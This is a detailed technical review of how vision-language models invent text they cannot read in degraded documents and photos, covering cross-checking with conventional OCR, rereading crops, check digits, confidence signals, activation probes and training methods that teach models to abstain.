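Lee and colleagues distinguish rewriting from filling a gap. He and colleagues tested gap-filling with degraded receipts and identity cards. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues built another benchmark for it, DocHallu, from 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images.

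### First check: compare with a conventional engine

These results suggest running a conventional OCR engine on the same image and aligning its output with the VLM's, word by word. Software can then mark every word that differs between the two outputs or appears in only one. A phrase in the VLM's output with no counterpart in the conventional transcription is worth checking first, since the VLM may have added it.

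The choice of engine for the comparison matters. Kraken, which had been trained on similar Greek editions, transcribed 53 percent of the lines in the real scans perfectly, compared with 27 percent for the best VLM and 21 percent for Tesseract, which lacked that training. Product names can also be confusing, since PaddleOCR-VL is a VLM but the similarly named PP-OCRv5 is a conventional engine.

The comparison produces many false alarms on poor scans. At DocTR's median WER of 25 percent, a 300-word page from the Uruguayan archive would have about 75 errors from DocTR alone. Having a language model clean up the conventional transcription first can replace visible noise with fluent mistakes. When Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B correct Kraken's Arabic text without seeing the image, the median CER rose by 4.5 points. It is safer to ignore most of the differences in ordinary words and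 look at those in names and numbers.

A second reading has so far helped automated checkers only a little. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes adding a conventional engine's output to the prompt of a large model used to detect hallucinations, which raised the model's average correlation score from 0.264 to 0.303. However, the task covered several kinds of hallucination, and the second reading could help with only some of them.

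This check misses errors that both systems make. For example, both can misread a blurred 3 as an 8. Gardella and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the two kinds of system fail in different places.

Using a second VLM instead of the conventional engine makes shared errors more likely. Agreement between VLMs is weakest as evidence where the context suggests an obvious answer. Two VLMs will probably disagree about an unreadable serial number, as several did about the unreadable patch in the Uruguayan archive, but they may well agree on a familiar word that isn't there. Both Qwen models in the Amazon study tended to restore the original spelling, so one model's output could seem to confirm the other's mistake.

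### Second check: read the field again

A reading that comes from the image should survive small changes to the image. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, turned this idea into a rule for accepting or withholding a transcription:

1. Make five versions of a small crop, the original and four others with slight shifts, different edges or a different scale.
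2. Have the same model read each version with the same prompt, and discard any reading too long to fit in the crop.
3. Accept the most common reading if at least three readings remain, at least half of them match it exactly, and the others don't differ from it too much. Otherwise, withhold the answer.

They tested three models on two collections of short text crops. On one collection, Gemma 3's mean CER fell from 7.4 percent on all crops to 3.7 percent on the 94.9 percent that the rule accepted. For all three models on both collections, the rule gave a lower mean CER than a token-probability filter that accepted about as many readings.

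LLaVA-Phi3's mean character error rate fell the most, from 110.5 to 8.4 percent. Much of that drop came from removing runaway output. Of the readings that passed the rule, 23.3 percent still contained an error.

The default rule is also too lenient for amounts of money. Suppose three of the five readings of the invoice total are $7,840.00 and two are $1,840.00. The most common reading has 60 percent support and the two amounts differ by only one character, so the rule accepts $7,840.00, the wrong total. The strictest setting requires 90 percent support, so all five readings must agree. That setting lowered LLaVA-Phi3's accepted share on the same collection from 89.5 to 67.7 percent and Gemma 3's from 94.9 to 82.5 percent.

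Five readings took 4.5 times as long as one, so this check makes more sense for important fields than for whole pages. The crop should come from the original file, because the service may have shrunk the full page before the model read it. Short crops may also help because, as Yao, Liao and colleagues report in *PAR*, models rely less on the image as their output gets longer.

A cruder test is to cover the amount in the image and ask the model for it again. If the model gives the same answer, it can produce that amount without those pixels.

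Rereading misses any error that stays the same each time. If the model is strongly biased toward a certain word, shifting the image by a few pixels won't remove that bias. A consistent reading is therefore better evidence that a random code was read correctly than that a common surname was.

### Third check: sums and check digits

Some numbers on a document can be checked against others. If an invoice lists items at $1,200.00 and $480.00 and tax of $160.00, the total must be $1,840.00, so ordinary software can reject a transcribed total of $7,840.00 without using the image. A mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, and sometimes the mistake is on the original invoice.

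A total that matches the sum of the prices may still be wrong, because a VLM that can't read the printed total may add up the prices instead. If it has misread a price, the total it writes will be wrong too, but the two will still match. This is less likely if a conventional OCR engine reads the total separately, from a crop that excludes the prices.

Many account and card numbers contain a check digit, which is calculated from the other digits. Payment cards use the Luhn algorithm, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The sum must be a multiple of 10. For the short number 18408, the sum is 8 + 0 + 4 + 7 + 1 = 20, so the number is valid. If a model misreads the first digit as 7, the sum is 26 and the check fails.

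The Luhn algorithm catches every single-digit error, but a number a model invents at random has a 1 in 10 chance of passing. International bank account numbers (IBANs) use a stronger check, which a random number passes only about 1 time in 97. Neither check helps if the model copies a valid number from the wrong place on the page, and most dates, quantities and names have no check digit.

### Fourth check: review names and numbers first

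A person still has to compare some of the transcription with the image, and should start with the amounts, dates, identification numbers and names. These are hard to infer from the surrounding text, and a mistake in one can change who gets paid or who appears in a record. Most pages also have few enough of them for a reviewer to check them all, including those on which every system agreed.

The reviewer should read the field in the image before looking at the transcription, because a plausible answer can influence how a person reads blurred text. If the field is unreadable, the reviewer should delete the value and mark the gap, even when the model's guess seems likely. With lists, it helps to count the entries in both the image and the transcription. If the counts differ, an entry was added or left out, but the counts will still match if one entry was added and another omitted.

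Starting with names and numbers leaves errors in ordinary words for later, and some of those errors matter as much. For example, a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a witness statement. The reviewer should also go through the image from top to bottom and make sure each block of text has a counterpart in the transcription, because checking only the transcribed words can't reveal a passage the model skipped.

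## Using confidence signals to catch answers the model could not see

Checking every name and number against the image is slow. A reviewer could skip much of that work if each answer came with a score that was reliably low when the model couldn't see the detail. The score could be the confidence the model states, the probability of the tokens it wrote, or the output of a probe on its internal activations. In tests so far, stated confidence has been the weakest. Token probability and probes have often done much better, but token probability failed on the darkest photos, and probes often did much worse on questions unlike the ones they were trained on.

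| Signal | How to get it | Available for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number in the prompt | Yes, if the model complies |
| Token probability | Record it as the model writes | Only if the provider returns it |
| Probe | Record activations and train a classifier on labeled examples | No |
| Agreement among answers | Ask several times and compare | Yes, at the cost of extra requests |

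Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but the model generates the number as text, just as it generates the answer. The number may reflect how people usually express confidence rather than how well the image supports the answer.

A model computes token probabilities as it produces an answer, and software usually averages them. Suppose a model writes "The total is $47.85" in eight tokens, seven with a probability of 0.99 and one, the "7", with a probability of 0.30. The ordinary average is 0.90. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha et al., 2025) uses a geometric average, exp((1/n) Σ log pᵢ), which reacts more strongly to one unlikely token, but here it is still 0.85. For an amount of money, the lowest probability among the digits is more informative than either average.

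A high token probability doesn't show that the answer came from the image, because the surrounding text alone can make a word very likely. An invented serial number should be easier to catch, since the context doesn't favor any digit.

Most studies test whether a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Such a test counts a lucky guess at an illegible total as right and a misreading of a clearly legible digit as wrong. Other studies test whether the score distinguishes between questions that can be answered from the image and questions that can't, which is closer to what a reviewer needs here.

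Both kinds of study often report AUROC. When the task is to separate right answers from wrong ones, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Stated confidence on blurred and noisy photos

*Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are all old models now. The researchers had no access to token probabilities for these closed models, so they asked each one to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 percent. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to photos at five levels of severity. The table shows two of their published examples.

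| Severity | Claude 3 Opus: where was this blurred photo taken? | GPT-4V: what is on the sheep in this noisy photo? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Togetsukyo Bridge, Kyoto (90%) | Ear tag (95%) |
| 1 | Kyoto (80%) | Ear tag (100%) |
| 2 | Kyoto (75%) | Nothing unusual (95%) |
| 3 | Kyoto (70%) | Nothing unusual (100%) |
| 4 | Lake Como, Italy (75%) | Blue blanket or cover (90%) |
| 5 | Lake (60%) | Can't make out the details (30%) |

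The photo of the bridge does show Kyoto, and the sheep does have an ear tag. Claude's confidence mostly fell as the blur increased, so it carried some information. But Claude was more confident in the wrong answer, Lake Como, than in its last correct answer. Any cutoff high enough to reject Lake Como would also reject two of the four correct answers. GPT-4V's confidence was even less useful, since it reached 100 percent for a wrong answer.

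GPT-4V's final confidence score was 30 percent, in a response that said the details were illegible. Vohra and Xu's newer models reported high confidence when they labeled a code unreadable, because the score applied to that label. Such a response can therefore come with a low or a high score. A prompt should specify what the score measures, for instance the chance that the receipt shows $47.85.

Examples like these don't show how far confidence and accuracy differ overall. A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates:

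ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 60 right, which is 75 percent. It gives another 20 with 60 percent confidence and gets 12 right, which is exactly 60 percent. The calibration error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 percentage points.

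On 36 easy questions, all three models' average confidence was higher than their accuracy at every level of image degradation. On 29 harder questions about scenes in Japan, the calibration error rose clearly as the photos got worse, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. The models did worst on 13 difficult counting questions, for which they had to give a range they were 95 percent sure contained the true number. In most conditions, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it.

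GPT-4V had the lowest calibration error on the easy and hard questions. It also refused to answer more often than the other models when photos were blurred. Refusing is better than a wild guess, but Borszukovszki and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, so GPT-4V's score covers fewer of the worst images. The question sets are also small, because the researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

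### Two small models and a hundred photos of food

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) used open models and could therefore compare stated confidence with token probability. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM had to choose the dish shown in each of 100 food photos from four options. Each model was tested on every photo in 19 conditions, one clean and 18 with a different kind or severity of damage, giving 3,800 answers in total.

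Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The prompt may have contributed, because its sample reply gave a confidence of 85. Two prompts without a sample reply produced no usable confidence in five attempts each. SmolVLM gave a usable number once in 15 attempts across three prompts, so Ferdous measured only its token probability.

Qwen's token probability was much better at detecting errors, with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of the 17 conditions where the model made any. The range of 0.92 to 0.99 in the paper's abstract leaves out all three levels of glare, where the AUROC was 0.82, 0.85 and 0.91.

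Even the high values need caution, because Qwen made only one or two errors in nine of those 17 conditions. With a single error, AUROC is the share of right answers that scored higher than the one wrong answer. The published margins of error are misleadingly narrow in these cases because they come from resampling the same few errors. The table shows only the conditions with at least seven errors.

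| Damage to the photo | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, severe | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Downsampling, severe | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, moderate | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Glare, moderate | 93% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Glare, severe | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, severe | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability is clearly better in the first five rows, though most of those rows include only seven or eight errors. Its advantage disappears in severe low light. When Ferdous reduced the brightness to 15 percent and added noise, Qwen's accuracy fell from 99 percent on clean photos to 22 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its average token probability by only 0.06. Token probability ranked the answers no better than stated confidence did. SmolVLM had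 the same problem, with 42 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54 for token probability.

This may be partly because Ferdous averaged the probabilities across tokens. A dish name often takes several tokens, and once the model has written the first, the rest are easy to predict from the list of options, so the average can stay high even if the first token was a guess. Ferdous didn't test this explanation.

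The test's format also limits what it shows about illegible details. The model has to choose one of four dishes, with no option for a photo that is too dark. The task also needs little fine detail, so Qwen was still right 92 percent of the time after Ferdous shrank the photos to 15 percent of their width and enlarged them again. The same treatment would make small print on a receipt unreadable, so the good results for token probability on shrunken photos don't show that it would catch an invented total.

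The study also shows why a low calibration error can be misleading. A model that assigns 90 percent confidence to every answer and is right 90 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

For the same reason, recalibrating the scores doesn't solve the problem. Ferdous tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence scores by one rule with a single setting. The setting was chosen using clean photos, where Qwen was right 99 percent of the time but its confidence was about 0.90, so the rule raised its scores. Calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photos but rose from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light, where most answers were wrong. A setting chosen for dark photos might have lowered the error there, but it couldn't have helped separate right answers from wrong ones, because it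 would have left their confidence ranking unchanged.

### Asking the same question several times

A user who can't get token probabilities from a closed model can ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so if a model assigns similar probabilities to several answers, its repeated answers should differ.

Semantic entropy is one measure of the spread. Software groups answers with the same meaning and calculates −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If all ten answers give the same total, the entropy is 0. If five give one total and five give another, it is 0.69.

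Semantic entropy can flag a doubtful answer only if the model's answers vary when the image is unclear. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often don't. The vectors that represent an ambiguous image can favor one interpretation so strongly that the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Semantic entropy is then low even though the answer is doubtful.

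Some methods reword the question as well as altering the image to produce more variation. Huy and colleagues found that the rewording often caused most of the variation, so the result reflected the model's sensitivity to the prompt rather than the ambiguity of the image. Their method keeps the question fixed, changes the image slightly, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. They report that it beat earlier methods across five models and five sets of questions. The rereading check by Gong and colleagues uses the same principle for short pieces of text.

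Results on VAD-R, the benchmark of unedited photos, are consistent with this criticism. He and Chen tested whether several scores could separate its answerable questions from its unanswerable ones. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers, had an AUROC of 0.69 for both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. VL-Uncertainty, which rewords the question and alters the image, did worse, at 0.61 and 0.59. He and Chen did not test the method of Huy and colleagues.

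Grouping answers by meaning is also risky for numbers. "$47.85" and "$41.85" are similar in meaning, but only one can be the total. Yao and colleagues therefore compare answers character by character. Like the default rule in the rereading check, their comparison is too lenient for amounts and identification numbers, which should count as agreeing only if they match exactly.

### Reading the activations

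Probes need access to a model's internal activations and a set of labeled examples, but they don't depend on what the model says about itself. He and Chen recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-VL models at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They averaged the activations for answerable and unanswerable questions separately and used the difference between the averages to score new questions:

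z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is the activation vector for a question and c is the midpoint between the two averages. The vector d has length 1 and points from the unanswerable average toward the answerable one, and σ is a scaling factor. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

He and Chen calculated d from prompts that asked outright whether the image could answer the question, then used it to score activations from prompts that contained only the question. At layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUROC was 0.90 on 326 new questions, compared with 0.92 when the prompts for those questions also asked outright. At layer 22 of the 7B model, the figures were 0.94 and 0.95. He and Chen chose layer 22 because it gave the best result on these same 326 questions, so the 7B figures may be slightly too high.

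When given only the question, the 3B model declined to answer 13 percent of the unanswerable questions in the test set. Its activations therefore distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions far better than its answers did.

Pramono and colleagues set a harder test on TRAPSBench, the benchmark of simulated videos, by training a probe on one kind of missing evidence and testing it on another. With Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 across 12 combinations. A probe trained on videos with a wall in the way scored 0.76 on videos that ended too early, and the reverse scored 0.88. They chose the best of 37 layers for each combination after seeing the test results, so a working system would probably do somewhat worse.

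They also repeated the test using only unanswerable videos for which the model had invented an answer, each paired with its answerable counterpart. Average AUROC changed by no more than 0.03, so the probe was not just detecting when the model was about to decline. Results for Gemma and LLaVA models were similar on average, though some individual combinations scored close to chance.

The study by Yao and colleagues is the closest to the task of reading text in documents and street scenes. They recorded activations while a model wrote its answer and trained probes on them to predict whether the answer was correct. The best design used a separate probe for each layer and took a majority vote of the best five. The table shows how often each signal led to the right decision, either keeping a correct answer or withholding a wrong one, averaged over four datasets, one of which consists of videos.

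| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Agreement among five answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Probes on five layers | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The probes performed best, but for Gemma they were barely better than asking five times. On the videos, Qwen's stated confidence led to the right decision 63.5 percent of the time, but withholding every answer would have done about as well. On HierText, a collection of photos containing text, the cutoff for Gemma's stated confidence let almost every answer through, though only 37 percent were right.

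The probes also had the advantage of learning from labeled examples in the same collection that Yao and colleagues tested them on. On other collections, they often lost their lead. For Qwen, probes trained on questions about charts, maps and web pages made the right decision 76 percent of the time on similar questions but only 54 percent on the other three collections. Agreement among answers, which needed only a cutoff from the first collection, scored 68 percent on those three. Probes trained on the most varied collection transferred better, scoring 67 percent for each of the two models.

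In another test, the probes seemed to detect uncertainty in general. Yao and colleagues took probes trained on HierText and tested them on four altered versions of it. They covered text with white boxes, added noise to photos, changed questions to ask about text that wasn't there, or put a phrase such as "I'm not sure" before the model's answer. The probes averaged 82.5 percent accuracy and often did better than on the original photos.

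That result is hard to interpret. If nearly all the answers in an altered set were wrong, a probe that withheld most answers would score well without detecting why they were wrong. A probe could also react to the words "I'm not sure" rather than to doubt about the image. The researchers call the noisy photos blurred, but noise leaves different traces from blur or shrinking.

### Do models know that they cannot see?

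All of these results can be read as evidence that models detect when they can't see something but don't report it. Ferdous makes this claim in the paper's title. Pramono and colleagues conclude that the problem is expression, not perception, and He and Chen describe a gap between what a model represents and what it does.

VAD-R provides some good evidence for this view. Probes that received only the question or only the image performed no better than chance, so the signal seems to depend on comparing the two. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those probes trained on about 240 questions at a time, while the full version used 1,226. The same direction in the activations also separated answerable from unanswerable questions whether or not the prompt asked about answerability, which makes it less likely that asking creates the signal.

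However, a probe learns from labels that the model doesn't have. It can find a pattern in the activations, as *Telling Is Not Seeing* did for the amount of blur, even if the model doesn't use that pattern to choose an answer. Pramono and colleagues changed how often models declined to answer by shifting their activations along a direction. This shows that the direction can influence abstention, but not that a model normally relies on it.

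A classifier that detects when a model cannot see the answer on one benchmark may not work on others. He and Chen trained one on the scores that Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigned to every possible first token of its answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on VAD-R, but only 0.57 on TUBench and 0.56 on UNK-VQA. Some decline was to be expected, because those benchmarks include geometry problems with missing conditions and questions with altered wording. But scores this close to guessing suggest that the classifier had mostly learned the kinds of gap found in VAD-R, rather than a general signal that the model cannot see. The probes on TRAPSBench transferred better, but all its videos came from the same simulator.

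The results in severe low light are a more direct problem for Ferdous's title. Qwen's token probabilities hardly changed there, even though 78 percent of its answers were wrong. If the model knew when it was wrong, they should have fallen sharply. The damage that hid the dish may also have removed the evidence that anything was missing, so the model may have treated a dark, noisy photo as a poor match for three dishes and a better match for the fourth. Ferdous trained no probes, so the activations could still have contained signs of the errors that the token probabilities didn't show.

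The evidence supports the narrower claim that activations often contain information about whether a question can be answered from an image, and that models often fail to use it. It is uncertain whether this holds for a tiny illegible number on an otherwise clear page. VAD-R comes closest to testing this, but He and Chen report a single AUROC for all its kinds of missing evidence, and few of its questions are about unreadable text. The crossed receipts described earlier would be a harder test, because a probe trained on some documents would have to detect on new ones that the total is illegible while the date, in the same size of type, is legible.

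## Training a model to report that it cannot see well enough

If a model's activations often contain signs that an image lacks the information needed to answer a question, training might teach the model to act on them. Some researchers change the model's weights using examples or rewards, while others leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations as the model runs. Both approaches can make models decline to answer more often, but there is much less evidence that the models decline the questions they should.

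A training method has to make the model abstain more often when it cannot see well enough, while keeping it from declining questions it could answer. This behavior also has to carry over to kinds of image damage absent from the training data, and the reason the model gives for declining should be true.

### Labels for single letters

He and colleagues trained a model on legibility itself, using their benchmark of degraded documents, KIE-HVQA. It has 2,000 training samples and 400 test samples. The table shows what they wanted the model to do with "Beautiful", the partly covered word described earlier:

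| Letters | Label | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| B, a, u, f, u, l | Clear | Copy them exactly |
| e | Partly hidden but recognizable | Copy it and flag it as anomalous |
| t, i | Unrecognizable | Leave a space |

The correct transcription is therefore "Beau ful". To build test items from existing documents, the researchers located each letter of an answer, damaged some of the letters, and had several VLMs judge whether each damaged letter was still visible. So the labels depend partly on what VLMs could read, even though the scheme defines "recognizable" by what a person could read.

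The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked examples based on images of words in random fonts with varying amounts of damage. GPT-4o described each image in text, and DeepSeek-R1 used the description to write out the reasoning that led to the answer. Because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that accepts only text, the quality of its reasoning about legibility depended on GPT-4o's descriptions.

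The second stage used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and software gives each one a reward. It then compares each reward, rᵢ, with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

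The reward depends on edit distance, the count of single-character edits that also underlies the character error rate:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer string

The software calculates this similarity for the letters the model lists as clear, the letters it lists as unclear, and the final transcription. The reward is a weighted sum of the three.

Suppose the model writes "Beautiful" and lists every letter as clear. Its transcription is two edits from "Beau ful", so the similarity is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. Its list of clear letters is three edits from "Bauful", which gives 0.67, and its empty list of unclear letters scores 0. If the three parts have equal weight, the reward is 0.48. A fully correct answer gets 1.

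A reward based only on the transcription would therefore penalize invented letters only slightly, since inventing two lowers the reward by just 0.22. Comparing answers within the group amplifies this difference. If one of four answers is fully correct and the other three invent the letters, the correct one gets an Aᵢ of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four invent the same letters, however, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The supervised stage makes this less likely because it teaches the model to leave gaps in at least some answers.

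### What the KIE-HVQA scores measure

The table shows the average similarity scores, multiplied by 100. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Clear letters | Unclear letters | Final transcription | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 20.0 | 24.2 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| After supervised stage | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
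| After reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

He and colleagues describe this result as an improvement of about 28 percentage points over GPT-4o in "hallucination-free accuracy". But the scores measure string similarity, not how many answers are free of invented text. If the 7 in $47.85 is illegible and a model supplies it anyway, the transcription still scores 83. The average could rise because the model invents less, reads better or follows the required format more closely.

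The answer format probably explains part of the gap. GPT-4o scored lower on clear letters than on unclear ones, which would be strange if the test measured only reading. On an ordinary test of reading text in scenes, GPT-4o scored 180, the same as the trained model. InternVL3-78B averaged 7.0 on KIE-HVQA, while the much smaller InternVL3-8B averaged 8.2. These models may often have failed to sort letters into the required lists, a task the trained model had practiced. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same format with undamaged images.

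The starting score is also doubtful. The published rows for the smallest Qwen model and the 72B version are identical in all 16 columns, and the smaller model is labeled "8B" although the researchers trained a 7B model. One row was probably copied by mistake, so the true gain from training could be larger or smaller than 36.5 points.

The gain from reinforcement learning is easier to interpret, because the model had already learned the format in the supervised stage. The researchers also tried rewarding only some parts of the answer:

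| Reward | Clear letters | Unclear letters | Final transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear letters only | 50.6 | 44.2 | 53.3 |
| Final transcription only | 51.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| All three parts | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 |

The supervised model had already scored 57.3 on unclear letters. If all the runs started from that model, rewarding only clear letters lowered this score by 13 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore undo some of what a model has learned about unclear letters if the reward doesn't cover them.

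The study doesn't report false abstention, and the scores on clear letters don't show it separately, because a low score could mean that the model misread the letters, left them out or put them in the wrong list. On three standard tests of reading scenes and documents, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original. This is indirect evidence that training did not make the model much too cautious.

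Evidence that the training transfers is also limited. The trained model beat GPT-4o by 34 and 31 points on the two subsets of existing document images, but by only 14.5 points on identity cards with invented details. One of the first two subsets came from WildReceipt, part of which was also in the training data. The study doesn't test whether a model trained on one kind of damage, such as blur, can handle another, such as text that a service has shrunk.

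### Deciding before answering

He and Chen proposed a method called Rep2Act, which makes the model decide whether to answer before it writes anything else. The model first writes A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then an explanation, and finally an answer or a refusal. With b as the decision, r as the explanation and a as the final response, the probability of the whole output is:

P(b, r, a) = P(b) × P(r | b) × P(a | b, r)

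Each probability also depends on the image and the question. Because the decision comes first, it can influence everything that follows. Training minimizes a sum of four losses:

L = L_LM + L_route + 0.2 × L_margin + L_RC

- L_LM is the usual loss for imitating the training examples.
- L_route trains a small classifier to predict A or U from activations in the later layers.
- L_margin = max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U)), where v_A and v_U are the scores the model gives to the two decision tokens. The sign s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. The loss is 0 only if the right token leads by at least 1.
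- L_RC = max(0, 0.1 − g), where g is how much less likely the correct explanation and response become, on average per token, when the wrong decision comes before them. This loss discourages the model from writing U and then answering anyway.

When the model runs, software combines the classifier's probability with the probability from the two decision tokens, then chooses A or U, whichever has the higher combined probability. The classifier gets 50 percent of the weight for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 15 percent for the 7B model.

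The training data consisted of 1,226 questions from VAD-R, the researchers' benchmark of unedited photos, and 3,406 from other collections. The table gives results on VAD-R's 300 test questions. The last two figures for the trained 7B model were calculated from its results by type of question.

| Model | Right choice between answering and declining | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
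|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.67% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with Rep2Act | 86.33% | 86.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.33% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Rep2Act | 88.67% | 89.3% | 12.0% |

Both trained models became far better at declining unanswerable questions, but they also declined about one in eight answerable ones. This error was more common for text and symbols, where each model declined 5 of the 21 answerable questions. The two models correctly declined 20 and 19 of the 21 unanswerable questions in that group. These groups are small, but the false abstentions would matter to someone trying to read a legible label.

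Much of the improvement is also possible without training. When He and Chen asked the original 7B model outright whether each question was answerable, it was right 83.4 percent of the time, only about five points below the trained version. For the 3B model, the gap was about 12 points. The larger Qwen3.6-27B scored 91.3 percent when asked the same way, higher than either trained model. Rep2Act adds the ability to make this check without being asked and act on the result when a user asks an ordinary question.

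Training the 3B model to imitate short answers and refusals raised its abstention recall to only 28 percent, with 2 percent false abstention. Adding written reasoning to those examples raised recall to 73.3 percent, but also raised false abstention to 18.7 percent.

With a decision token but neither L_margin nor L_RC, the model made the right choice 73 percent of the time. Adding either loss raised this to about 78 percent, and adding both raised it to 86.33 percent. With L_margin alone, the response contradicted the decision token in 11 percent of cases. L_RC reduced these contradictions to less than 1 percent, which helps explain why the two losses worked better together.

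### Rep2Act on unfamiliar questions

He and Chen also tested the trained 3B model on TUBench, which includes kinds of unanswerable questions that were not in the model's training data. The table gives the model's abstention F1.

| TUBench questions about | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots of code | 7.0 | 42.1 |
| Photos | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| Geometry diagrams | 23.2 | 40.1 |
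| Tables with blanked cells | 19.0 | 62.2 |
| Average | 29.6 | 53.3 |

The average rose above the scores of GPT-4 Turbo (37.1) and GPT-4o (52.2), though GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher, at 53.5. But a model that declined every question would average about 65, higher than all of them.

The training didn't help on the photos, which are the closest match to questions about illegible details. F1 fell slightly, and accuracy in choosing whether to answer fell from 71.4 to 68.2 percent. All the gains came from code, geometry and tables, where the model had rarely declined to answer before. The gains are some evidence that the training transferred, but not that the model became better at judging what can be seen in a photo.

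Results on UNK-VQA, the collection of altered photos and questions, were also weak. The trained model chose correctly between answering and declining 55.4 percent of the time, up from 50.6 percent. Declining every question would have been right 53.8 percent of the time.

The training barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in photos, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 79.56 to 79.25 percent and the 7B model's from 83.75 to 83.62 percent. Accuracy would have fallen much further if the models had declined 12 percent of those questions. The false abstentions on VAD-R therefore seem to result from its difficult questions rather than a general tendency to decline.

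### Refusals that also contain an answer

Training can make models refuse far more often, but the refusals may still be flawed. Suresh and colleagues compared four training methods on three small models, using 10,000 training examples and 900 unanswerable test questions. Neither these questions nor those in their comparison of instructions tested legibility.

The first method was supervised fine-tuning. The others learn from pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair is:

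−log σ(β × [log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

P is the probability the model currently gives a reply, and P₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. ORPO and SimPO also learn from pairs of better and worse replies but do not need the frozen copy.

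The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions each model refused to answer when given no added instruction. The figure in parentheses is the percentage of replies that mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer, using the higher result from two prompts.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 (1.8) | 87.7 (30.8) | 40.4 (6.3) | 83.9 (33.2) | 20.0 (2.8) |
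| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 (2.4) | 90.3 (22.8) | 31.1 (2.1) | 87.3 (13.4) | 27.7 (3.2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 (5.3) | 94.9 (17.7) | 88.7 (24.1) | 94.2 (22.3) | 38.9 (7.9) |

Supervised training and ORPO had large effects on all three models, while SimPO had only small ones. The effect of DPO varied widely between models. It barely changed InternVL3-8B but raised Qwen's refusals by 54 points.

A mixed reply about the receipt might be "The total can't be determined from this image. The total is $47.85," which is still confabulation. Some mixed replies may have been reasonable hedged guesses, but the flag didn't distinguish them from contradictions. The main increases in refusal remained when the researchers excluded all mixed replies, so contradictory replies alone didn't cause them.

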